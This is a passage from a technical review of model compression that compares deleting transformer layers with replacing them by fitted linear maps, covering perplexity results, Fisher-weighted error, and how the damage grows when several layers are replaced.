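| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Deleting layers in Llama raises perplexity by 19.9 points. Replacing the same layers with fitted linear maps raises it by 13.1, which is 6.8 points less than deletion. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the fitted maps hurt the model more than deletion does.

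The comparison between the middle columns favours deletion, because the researchers picked layers that could be deleted with little damage. Picking layers that can be replaced with little damage favours replacement instead. Su and colleagues used a search to select layers with the maps in place, and when they then left out the maps, perplexity rose about fourfold on average. The fairest overall comparison uses the best layers for each method, and replacement does better in all four models. But part of the measured benefit of a fitted map then comes from choosing layers that suit it.

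### Small errors in variance, large errors in function

A fitted map can do worse than deletion even though its squared error on the text used for fitting can't be noticeably larger than deletion's. Overfitting and interactions between several maps could contribute. A more general reason is that squared error weights every direction of the stream equally, while some directions affect the rest of the model more than others.

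Su and colleagues make this precise. If a replacement changes the stream by a small error δ, the resulting change in the model's predictions is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

Here F is the *Fisher information* matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction of the residual stream. The change in predictions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Squared error is the special case in which the predictions are equally sensitive to every direction.

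For example, suppose the output has a total variance of 1,000, and a fitted map makes errors in two directions. In the first, the squared error is 10 and the sensitivity is 0.001. In the second, the squared error is 0.1 and the sensitivity is 10. The full-stream R² is 0.990, and the damage is 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505. Eliminating the first error would raise R² to 0.9999 but reduce the damage only to 0.5.

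In the *ReplaceMe* results, for example, the least-squares map has the smallest squared error on the fitting text by construction, but the model has lower perplexity with the map fitted by cosine similarity. Each result uses only one map, so interactions between maps can't explain the difference.

For the same reason, scores based on variance or similarity do not reliably predict which layers a researcher can replace. Whipp's update scores did not predict the rise in perplexity. Yom Din and colleagues used R² to decide which layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 to skip with fitted matrices. This worked well when they kept up to half of the layers, but other schemes did better when they kept more. Su and colleagues found that the unweighted squared error ranked runs of layers inconsistently across models. When they chose runs by the cosine distance between input and output, their choice was within 5%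 of the best at only 2 of 22 run lengths. When they instead used each token's error weighted by the gradient of the loss, as an approximation to F, their choice was within 5% at 19 of the 22.

Averages over tokens can hide damage too. For block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that the matrix raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 or more on the worst 5%. An increase of 0.45 means the model gives the correct token about 36% less probability.

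A layer can also be replaceable for one purpose, such as preserving perplexity, but not for another. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Su and colleagues found that the layers that matter least for WikiText perplexity include middle layers that matter a great deal for MMLU, a knowledge test with four answer options per question. When they removed a quarter of the layers, the models shortened to preserve perplexity scored 24% to 28% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Models that lost deeper layers instead scored 67% and 68%.

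### From one layer to several

Even if replacing any one layer with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, replacing many together can raise it a lot. In Balogh's tests on GPT-2 Medium, replacing any single block from 2 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, replacing four of the blocks would raise it by at most 10%, and replacing twelve by at most 34%. The measured increases were 17.9% and 246%, although Balogh used somewhat different test text when replacing several blocks.

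Fine-tuning can hide this damage. After Balogh replaced four blocks with linear maps and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, perplexity fell to 10.2% below the original, and to 13.5% below with further training. An intact model given the same amount of training improved by 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the training, and the linear blocks were still slightly worse than the nonlinear ones. This comparison doesn't support Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear blocks had been harmful. A version with gates improved by 17.3%, more than the intact model, but it kept the nonlinear blocks and mixed them with the linear maps.

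Salfati attributes such growth to each replacement changing the inputs to later layers. This explanation applies whenever researchers fit every map to the intact model, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Su and colleagues tried two ways of refitting later maps to the modified model and neither helped.

They also found that layers interact even without fitted maps. Apart from a few critical layers, deleting two nearby layers harms the model more than the sum of deleting each alone, and this extra harm fades as the layers get further apart. Replacing each deleted layer with its average update doesn't remove the extra harm, so they attribute it to the lost computation. This may be because either layer can compensate when only the other is missing.

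A single map across a run of neighbouring layers can capture some of this interaction, because it is fitted to their combined effect. Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced eight layers of Llama 3 8B with one, four or eight linear maps. Perplexity was 21.2 with one map, 16.1 with four, and 38.0 with eight, where each map replaced a single layer.

Separate runs of layers still interact when linear maps replace them. When Su and colleagues replaced two pairs of layers, the sum of the degradation from each pair explained 80% to 90% of the variation in total degradation. With six pairs, the sum explained at most 44%, and in the worst case it predicted the total less accurately than the average degradation did.
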